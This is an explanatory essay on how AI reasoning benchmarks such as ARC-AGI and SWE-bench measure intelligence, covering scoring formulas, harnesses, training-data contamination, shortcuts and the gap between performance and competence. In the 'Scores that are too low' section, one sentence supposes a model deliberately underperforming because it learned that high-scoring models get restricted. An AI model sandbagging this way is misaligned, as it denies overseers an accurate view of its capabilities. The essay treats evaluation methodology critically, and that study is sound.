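Gemini's improvement on the pictured scales doesn't show why the newer model does better. Google might have built a model that is good at working out unfamiliar problems, or trained one on many pictures of scales. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that practising on many similar problems can add skill without adding intelligence.

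### Chollet's definition

Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system gains new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) shortens this to "skill-acquisition efficiency". On this view, skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough hand-written rules or practice data.

Leaving out the weights for how much each task matters, Chollet's formula is roughly

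intelligence = average over tasks of [generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalization difficulty is how far the test situations differ from what the system has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge it has at the start, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Suppose two programs reach the same level at a board game, with a difficulty of 1 and priors of 0.2 for both. One needs 0.3 units of experience and scores 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 2. The other needs 4.8 units and scores 1 ÷ (0.2 + 4.8) = 0.2. By this measure the fast learner is ten times as intelligent, although both programs end up playing equally well.

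Nobody can calculate this exactly, because the full version relies on Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's definition does. Outsiders can't even make a rough estimate for a commercial language model, because they don't know what data it was trained on. Chollet's practical solution was a test on which everyone should have similar priors and the same few examples to learn from. If that works, a higher score means more efficient learning, and nobody has to measure priors or experience.

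### Grid puzzles

Chollet published the test, now called ARC-AGI-1, alongside the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours. The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects hold together and that shapes have an inside and an outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

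Here is a small invented example. The digits stand for colours (0 is black, 3 green and 6 magenta), because language models usually receive the grids as numbers:

```
Example 1
3 3 3 0 0        3 3 3 0 0
3 0 3 0 0   ->   3 6 3 0 0
3 3 3 0 0        3 3 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0

Example 2
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0   ->   0 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 0 0        0 3 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0

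Test
3 3 3 3 0 3 3 3
3 0 0 3 0 3 0 3   ->   ?
3 3 3 3 0 3 0 3
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

In Example 1, a green ring surrounds a black cell, which turns magenta. In Example 2, the green shape has a gap in its side, and nothing changes. The rule is to fill any area that green completely encloses. In the test grid, the left shape encloses two cells and the right shape is open at the bottom, so the second row becomes 3 6 6 3 0 3 0 3 and the other rows stay the same.

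Another rule fits both examples: a black cell turns magenta if the cells above, below, left and right of it are all green. This rule changes nothing in the test grid, because the two enclosed black cells are next to each other. Most people will never consider it, since they see a shape with an inside. A machine without that habit needs another basis for choosing the right rule.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles combine more steps. A harder version of this example might include a small key in one corner that pairs the size of each shape with a fill colour. According to the ARC-AGI-3 paper, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

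### From 20 to 91 percent

ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, keeps some puzzles secret. Its competitions use a fully private set, and the systems run offline. It tests commercial models over the internet with a semi-private set, which could conceivably leak. Anyone can download the public set and train on it.

| Date | Test | System | Puzzle set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
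| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner | Private | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best competition system | Private | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3, 6 samples per puzzle | Semi-private | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3, 1,024 samples per puzzle | Semi-private | 87.5% |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | Private | 24% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 with software by the company Poetiq | Public | 75% |
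| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | Private | 91.25% |

The 2020 winner searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape. The 2024 record came from test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters using the examples in the new puzzle before it answers. o3 instead reasoned at length in text. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* puts the cost of its two runs at about $26 and $4,560 per puzzle. The more expensive run used 172 times as much computing and scored 12 points higher. It made about a thousand attempts at each puzzle, and a person who needed that many would not seem an efficient learner.

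Costs then fell quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner scored 24 percent on the harder test at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. Poetiq's system scored 75 percent at under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, but that score is on the public set and isn't comparable with scores on the private set.

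The final ARC-AGI-2 competition ended in December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85 percent mark needed for the Grand Prize, and that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25 percent. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that this score came from hidden puzzles.

Another of that year's systems shows how such a result is possible on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes compressing an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to fit on four graphics chips. Several copies of the model independently write programs to transform the grids, test them on the examples, and discard or repair any that give wrong outputs. The system also reviews the remaining programs and revises the answers. It scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard.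 In the worked puzzle, testing on the examples would eliminate a program that filled every gap, but both rules described above would pass, so the model would still have to choose well between them.

These scores are well above those of ordinary people. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76 percent on the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and 64 percent on the harder public evaluation puzzles. The same post notes that ARC Prize lists an average of 60 percent for ARC-AGI-2 but does not make clear which puzzles that figure covers. The 91.25 percent score is therefore almost certainly higher than the average person's, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

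### What the models had already learned

A higher score means more efficient learning only if the solvers had similar experience beforehand, and ARC Prize found evidence that at least one model already had plenty of experience with ARC-AGI. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of digits without mentioning ARC-AGI or explaining what the digits meant. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. If it had assigned the ten colours at random, it would have got both right one time in 90.

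This is strong evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI material in training and recognised the format. It doesn't show that the model had seen the private puzzles, which ARC Prize keeps secret, and knowing that 3 is green doesn't reveal any puzzle's rule. But the ARC-AGI-3 paper describes how familiarity with the format could raise scores. A developer can have a model invent and solve new puzzles, check the answers automatically, train the model on the reasoning that succeeded, and repeat the process. After millions of puzzles, most private ones will resemble at least one that the model has practised on. ARC Prize believes this has happened with the leading models, "either incidentally or intentionally".

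The developer would not have breached the test's secrecy, and the score would fairly measure how well the model solves grid puzzles. It would be a much worse measure of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because his formula divides by practice and nobody outside the company knows how much the model had. The competition scores have the same weakness, since the 2025 winners openly trained on synthetic puzzles. The jump from 24 to 91 percent in a year is therefore a real gain in capability, but nobody can tell how much of it is a gain in learning efficiency.

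### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls, or how to win. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help.

Suppose a player presses a key and a blue square moves one cell to the right. The player can now guess what the key does and which object they control. If the square stops when it touches a red block, the block is probably a wall. If a coloured cell elsewhere changes when the square crosses a certain spot, that suggests a switch and perhaps a door. The player also has to guess what counts as winning, and can only check by trying. ARC Prize divides this process into exploring, building a model of the game, setting a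 goal, and planning and carrying out a route to it. A grid puzzle provides the examples and the goal, so it mainly tests model-building.

The designers avoided numbers, letters, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". Every game has at least six levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones. To check that a new game was different enough from an existing one, the designers asked whether a single program that solved both could be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar.

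Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. These hidden games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so a model trained on imitations of the public games should gain less on them. This should reduce the problem of synthetic practice but doesn't rule it out, since a developer can also train on a wide variety of invented games.

### How ARC Prize scores a game

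The score depends on how many actions a player needs, including those spent on finding out how the game works. ARC Prize invited about ten members of the public to try each game for the first time. For each level, it ranks those who completed it by number of actions and takes the one in the middle as the baseline, or the slower of the middle two if the number is even. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* then gives the formula:

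level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that needs as many actions as the human baseline scores 100 percent on the level. One that needs twice as many scores (1/2)² = 25 percent, and one that needs three times as many scores 11 percent. ARC Prize squares the ratio so that trial and error earns little. It also stops official runs of expensive models after five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so such a model scores either zero or at least 4 percent on each level.

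The game score is an average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. Here is an invented five-level game:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | AI actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (the maximum) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

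The weights add up to 15, so the game score is 6.46 ÷ 15 ≈ 43 percent. The AI couldn't have scored more than 10 ÷ 15 ≈ 67 percent without finishing the fifth level, however fast it had been on the first four. The total score is the average over all games.

The ARC-AGI-3 paper gives two different maximums for a level. The maximum is 115 percent in the text, but the equation applies the limit before squaring, as min(1.15, h/a)², where h is the human baseline and a is the AI's number of actions, which allows 1.15² ≈ 132 percent. The difference can matter when fast levels make up for a slow one. If an AI easily beats the baseline on levels 1 to 4 but needs twice as many actions as the baseline on level 5, it scores (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 85 percent on the game with a maximum of 115 percent, and 96.5 percent with a maximum of 132 percent. The scoring rules square the ratio first and then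 limit the result to 1.15, so the text is almost certainly right and the equation wrong.

The score counts only actions, which are one kind of experience. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points, while the people had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game. The formula also leaves out what the player learned before the game, including all of a model's training and a person's lifetime of experience, which probably included some video games. The score therefore measures how efficiently a player learns from a new game, which is an important part of Chollet's definition but not all of it.

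### What "humans can solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. This means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. Different people could finish different games, and the average person finishes far fewer than all of them.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. The private games are harder. The two-person rule is quite lenient. If only one person in five could finish a game, at least two of ten testers would finish it 62 percent of the time.

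The forum user momom2 objects in *momom2's Shortform* that the baseline comes only from people who succeeded, and that ARC Prize doesn't report the average person's score. Both complaints are fair. If two of ten testers complete the last level of a game, the slower of those two sets the baseline, and an AI that matches it has done better than the eight who didn't finish. A score of 100 percent is therefore well above the human average. OpenAI later estimated from the published game records that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the estimate fits the completion rate.

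momom2 also calls the result "close to a binary metric", which turned out to be wrong, because later models scored all the way from 8 to 100 percent. The complaint that the score can't show superhuman performance still stands. Because no game score can exceed 100 percent, a model that plays every level in half the human number of actions gets the same total as one that only matches people.

ARC Prize originally scored the test more harshly, with the second-best player on each level as the baseline and level scores capped at 100 percent. It later changed the baseline to the median because a lucky early choice in one game could decide who used the fewest actions, and it raised the cap so that one weak level wouldn't spoil the score for an otherwise excellent game. These changes added only about half a percentage point to scores.

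### Scores through 2026

When the test launched in March, the best model scored 0.5 percent. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave two newer models 0.43 and 0.18 percent. Progress then became very fast. The table shows scores on the semi-private games. The standard harness is ARC Prize's own minimal software, while a provider adapter uses the model developer's system for storing what the model has worked out so far:

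| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | no figure |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | no figure |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no figure |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | no figure |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no figure |

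In September, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The model reduced unfamiliar games to compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them.

The average person would probably score below 48 percent on the semi-private games, since those are harder than the public ones. If so, all three models in the December rows do better than the average person, even with the standard harness. But ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Small turn-based games test only a narrow range of those skills.

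The offline competition shows that this ability isn't limited to the largest commercial models. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent, though nobody claimed the $700,000 Grand Prize. ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as discovering existing rules.

### Model or whole system?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same games differ by 37 points. That is more than the gap between most of the competing models, so it matters a great deal which score people quote.

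OpenAI had already raised this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported two problems with the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 frames would fit, and the model would begin to lose the early part of a long game.

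OpenAI's researchers then kept Sol's reasoning from one move to the next and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text. The researchers argue that these settings are not designed specially for winning games, because OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

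ARC Prize objects mainly to specialised harnesses. A developer who knows the games can write so much strategy into the software that the score measures the developer's intelligence. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves. It also tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness from Duke University, built using a few public games. The harness raised the score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the score was 0 with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that such software doesn't help with games its designers haven't prepared for, and that a fair test puts the model in the position of a person walking into the testing centre for the first time. Giving every model the same minimal software also makes it easier to compare companies.

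One result on the public games supports this caution. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. With Claude models, the harness reached about 99 percent. But they used a stronger model to rerun games that scored below 80, kept the better result for each, and tested only public games. Their method may well be good, but the 99 percent is weak evidence of how it would do on a first attempt at a hidden game.

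These arguments are much less convincing against OpenAI's two settings. Neither setting contains anything about the games, and Astra scored its 99.9 percent on hidden games. ARC Prize says people and models received identical information, but the people also kept their memory from one move to the next. The adapter is therefore the fairer condition for comparing models with people.

The standard harness is still useful for comparing one company's model with another's. It shows how well a model copes when it has to choose what to write down, and outsiders can read those notes, whereas the adapter carries over reasoning that they can't see. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. Its results for GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort show how much memory matters:

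| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |

More reasoning helped a lot with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none. A likely explanation is that Astra spent much of the extra reasoning under the standard harness working out the same game again after every move. But Constantin's title goes too far. The adapter contains no knowledge of how to play the games,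 so the ability to learn them came from the model, and the adapter let the model use it.

Comparisons between models are misleading when the harness changes too. Constantin points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar comparison from July, between Sol's 38.3 percent with OpenAI's settings and Claude Opus 5's official 30.2 percent. Sol's score also came from the easier public games, so it is poor evidence that Sol was better than Opus 5 at the test.

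### Perception or planning?

Memory may not be the only limit on scores. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, November 2026) argues that models fail mostly because they misread the screen, not because they plan badly. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in four formats. The human baseline was about 10 actions.

| What the model received | Actions needed |
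|---|---|
| The grid as 4,096 numbers | Failed after 200–300 |
| A picture of the grid | 12–24 |
| A picture and a description of the layout | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run code | 6 |

On the official scale, the model's score rose from 0 to somewhere between 17 and 69 percent when a picture replaced the numbers. The format is the obvious explanation, since the game and the model stayed the same. But Banwait ran each condition only once, on a single easy level, and the same model might have scored quite differently on another attempt.

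A second experiment used a harder level. With screenshots alone the model ran out of actions, but it finished in 6 actions when Banwait added a briefing that explained what each object was and how the game worked. This shows that the model could plan once it knew the rules. Banwait goes further and concludes that the model could plan all along and had only misperceived the game. That doesn't follow, because the briefing also explained the rules, which players of ARC-AGI-3 are supposed to discover for themselves. Without the briefing, the model may have seen the objects correctly but failed to work out what they did.

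The ARC-AGI-3 paper says the opposite, that perception and the text format are not limiting factors. Its evidence is that Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent with the Duke harness, which used the same format. This isn't conclusive either, because the harness let the model run code on earlier frames, and code can both search for past moves and find the edges of objects in a grid of numbers. Both sides may have measured a mixture of better perception and better memory.

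Results from stronger systems count against Banwait's broader claim that performance on the test depends mainly on perception. Banwait's system, which converts each frame into a list of objects and relations, scored 16.53 on the hidden competition games. Frieder's system used the same open model, the same type of chip and the same nine-hour limit, and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Its agents tested guesses in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files for later use. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to one cause, but the results suggest that good record-keeping can matter at least as much as a better description of the screen.

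GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 percent is even harder to explain if perception is the main limit. OpenAI says that the games return each frame as text, and the adapter changes the model's memory without changing how it receives the frames. Misreading numbers may have seriously handicapped Gemini 3.1 Pro, as it did other models on picture puzzles, but it evidently didn't stop Astra from learning nearly every game.

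## When performance misleads and what internal evidence adds

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed a game level when it received the screen as numbers but completed it when it received a picture, so the failure was poor evidence of whether it could learn the game. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on one occasion, from competence, the underlying ability. Performance can understate competence, as when a tired speaker garbles a sentence in their own language, or overstate it, as when a tourist recites a phrase perfectly without knowing what it means.

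Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction between performance and competence to machines. Image-recognition programs match people's accuracy on many tasks but also make errors that no person would. Firestone asks how to tell which differences reflect a real lack of ability and which are superficial. One suggestion is to give people and machines similar limits. A program that must choose from a fixed list of labels can't answer "a pattern of yellow stripes", so people should face the same restriction before anyone concludes that the program sees the picture differently from them.

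### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin named Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him. Hans also answered correctly when strangers asked the questions, which seemed to rule out a secret signal from von Osten. In 1904, a commission of experts found no trickery.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions. In some tests, one person whispered a number to Hans and a second person whispered another, so nobody present knew the sum. In others, Hans couldn't see the questioner. Hans nearly always failed both kinds of test. Pfungst noticed that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and raised their heads a little when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could start and stop the tapping by making these movements on purpose, without asking a question.

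| Condition | If Hans calculates | If Hans watches the questioner | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible questioner who knows the answer | Right | Right | Right |
| Nobody knows the answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Questioner out of sight | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Years of correct answers gave almost no evidence about whether Hans was calculating or watching his questioner, because he would have given them either way. Suppose a horse using either method would be right 95 percent of the time when it could see a questioner who knew the answer. A correct answer would then be equally likely under both explanations, so even a thousand of them would leave the odds unchanged. If nobody present knew the answer, a calculating horse would still be wrong only 5 percent of the time, while a watching horse would be wrong perhaps 95 percent of the time. Each wrong answer would therefore multiply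 the odds in favour of watching by 95 ÷ 5 = 19, and three would multiply them by 19³ = 6,859.

Pfungst reached his conclusion from behaviour alone, without examining the horse's brain. He also found that Hans could read movements so small that the people making them were unaware of them, an ability nobody had been testing.

### Contamination

A model that has seen a test's answers in training resembles a student who has seen the exam paper. Suppose a share c of the questions have leaked, and the model gets a share m of these right and a share p of the others. Its score is then

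score = (1 − c) × p + c × m

If 40 percent of a test's questions have leaked, and the model gets all of those right but only half of the rest, it scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 70 percent. It would score 50 percent on new questions of the same kind. Outsiders usually don't know what share of the questions leaked or how many of those the model gets right, so they can't correct the 70 percent and have to write new questions.

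SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of AI programming after its release in August 2024, had this problem. Its 500 tasks come from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and must fix the fault without seeing the tests that check its work. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers vetted the tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. The company's researchers had used GPT-5 to elicit details of the problems from three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce parts of some original problems or fixes. Gemini 3 Flash quoted details of one fix when given only the problem's identification number.

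OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its o3 model had often failed and found that 59.4 percent of them, or about 82, were seriously flawed. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected fixes that worked. The flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the whole set. If nobody could solve these without inside knowledge, an excellent programmer who had never seen the projects would score at most about 84 percent, compared with 80.9 percent for the best model at the time.

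The faulty tests lowered the scores of models that solved the problems honestly, but models could also score higher by remembering material from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled that a later version of the software had added an option, which the hidden tests required but the problem description didn't. On a 500-problem test, 31 problems are worth about six percentage points, as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. Memory may not explain the whole rise, and OpenAI didn't estimate how much it contributed, but a gain of a few points was no longer reliable evidence of better programming.

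Newer problems reduce contamination, but they don't fix bad scoring. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which seemed to have less contamination. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July, after finding that roughly 30 percent of the 731 public tasks were broken. In a reply to the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a reader describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24 percent of it unsolvable.

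### Shortcuts and the ConceptARC study

A model can also score too well on questions it has never seen. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a program that identified skin cancers in photographs partly by looking for a ruler. Photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one, so the cue worked on the test, but it would be useless to a patient who photographed a mole at home. Hans also relied on a cue that accompanied the right answer only under the usual conditions.

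ConceptARC is useful for detecting shortcuts because its puzzles are simple. It has 480 grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-1, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people originally solved 91 percent of them and GPT-4 solved 25 percent.

Two years later, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the puzzles to three newer models and asked each for its rule as well as its answer. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit them.

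In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. The two rules can give the same answer on an example and different answers on the test. In an invented case, if the top, middle and bottom objects in the example have 2, 6 and 3 cells, both rules remove the top and bottom ones. If they have 5, 2 and 4 cells in the test grid, the intended rule leaves the middle object and Gemini's rule leaves the top one. Gemini got the real puzzle wrong. On another puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4 used an equally odd rule about how often each colour appeared, and its answer happened to be right.

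These are the results with moderate reasoning effort and the ability to run code:

| Model | Correct answers, text | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct answers, pictures | Intended rule found, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

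Working from pictures, people got 73 percent right on their first attempt, and about 7 percent of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. Working from text, o3 got slightly more answers right than people did, but its score drops to about 55 percent if only correct answers with the intended rule count.

The human figure is less certain, because the researchers couldn't classify the rules behind another 19 percent of people's correct answers. People would score 68 percent if all of those rules captured the intended idea, and 54 percent, about the same as o3, if none did. People also never saw the puzzles as numbers, and might have used number-based shortcuts if they had. The study is therefore better evidence that o3's score overstated its grasp of the concepts than that people grasp them much better.

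A model's stated rule is more trustworthy than most model self-reports, because anyone can compare it with the answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the answer in more than 90 percent of the cases they checked, but a match doesn't prove that the model used the rule to reach its answer.

They also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on ARC-AGI puzzles with the digits replaced by symbols such as "@" and "%". Over two runs, its average score fell from 79 to 65 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The change should hardly affect a solver that had worked out the rules. They suspect that training on ARC puzzles had tied the model's skill to the usual digits, though symbols may also be harder for it to read.

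### Potemkin understanding

A model that can state a rule correctly may still be unable to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that it didn't. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

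Mancoridis and colleagues explain why such cases undermine exams. Call a way of understanding a concept f, and the correct way f\*. An exam can't include every possible question, so examiners choose a small set S that works as follows:

if f is a way that people understand the concept, and f agrees with f\* on every question in S, then f = f\*

Mancoridis and colleagues use "keystone set" for a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept. Suppose everyone either knows that a haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables or believes that the middle line has 8. One question about the middle line then shows who understands haiku. But a model might answer "7" and still accept any three-line poem as a haiku. The question is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands haiku in the same limited, predictable ways that people do.

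To test this, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise, produce and edit examples. They report "potemkin rates" of 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 each for producing and editing them.

The models were wrong about 28 percent of the time when recognising examples and 40 percent of the time when producing or editing them. The recognition figure is half the published rate, because the paper says that the researchers doubled that rate so that guessing would score 1. The forum post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* treats all three published rates as inflated and halves them, but the reported margins of error fit undoubled figures for producing and editing.

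The post's other, more serious objection is that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Nobody gave these tasks to people, so although the study shows a large gap between defining and using a concept, it can't show that the gap is larger than in people.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example of a concept and later to judge whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, but the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2 percent of the time. This kind of inconsistency, at least, was already disappearing in 2025.

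*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) is the best later test of both ideas. It gave newer models 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and, besides asking for the usual answer, tested five uses of each rule. The models had to write the rule as a program, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

| Model | Usual answer correct | All five uses correct |
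|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84–89% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84–89% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% |

Some of the drop is arithmetic. A model that passes each of five independent tests 80 percent of the time will pass all five only about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). The models' ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 did worst on the usual test but about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the five-part one, so someone who chose a model by its ARC score could easily pick one that is worse at using the rules it finds.

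On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five parts more than 8 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because there is no proper human baseline. The researchers kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues solved it in the usual way, and most people couldn't write the program at all. The models also mostly ran with low reasoning effort.

Beger and colleagues present one result as direct evidence of Potemkin understanding. When a model wrote a correct program but got another part of the task wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fully correct program will always disagree with a wrong answer. The result confirms that models sometimes misapply rules they can state, but people also do this when they make careless mistakes.

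### Scores that are too low

When ConceptARC puzzles are given as pictures, scores can instead greatly understate a model's ability to find rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the right grid only 5.8 percent of the time but found the intended rule four times as often, partly because models had trouble telling how many rows and columns a picture had.

A missing instruction can have a similar effect. When it runs SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI tells models not to modify the existing tests. Without this instruction, a model might rename a function to tidy the code and fail, even though the new code works. A model may also do badly on purpose, for example if it has learned that people restrict models with high scores, so a low score sets only a lower limit on what it can do.

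People may also judge a machine against an inflated idea of human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation", whether the subject is an animal or a machine. For example, people fail more than a quarter of ConceptARC's puzzles on the first attempt, even though the puzzles were designed to be easy for them. A reader who assumed that people solve nearly all of them would hold a machine to too high a standard.

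### How to design better tests

Pfungst's method also works for AI. A tester lists the ways a system could have reached its score, then looks for questions on which those explanations predict different results. Most good remedies are versions of this, and each deals with a different kind of error:

| Remedy | What it helps to detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | Memorised answers | Shortcuts that still work on the new questions |
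| Altered questions | Reliance on familiar details | Changes that make the task harder for everyone |
| Several formats | Trouble with reading or answering | Weaknesses that affect every format |
| Tests of the rule | Lucky answers and partial rules | Skills that the solver can't put into words |
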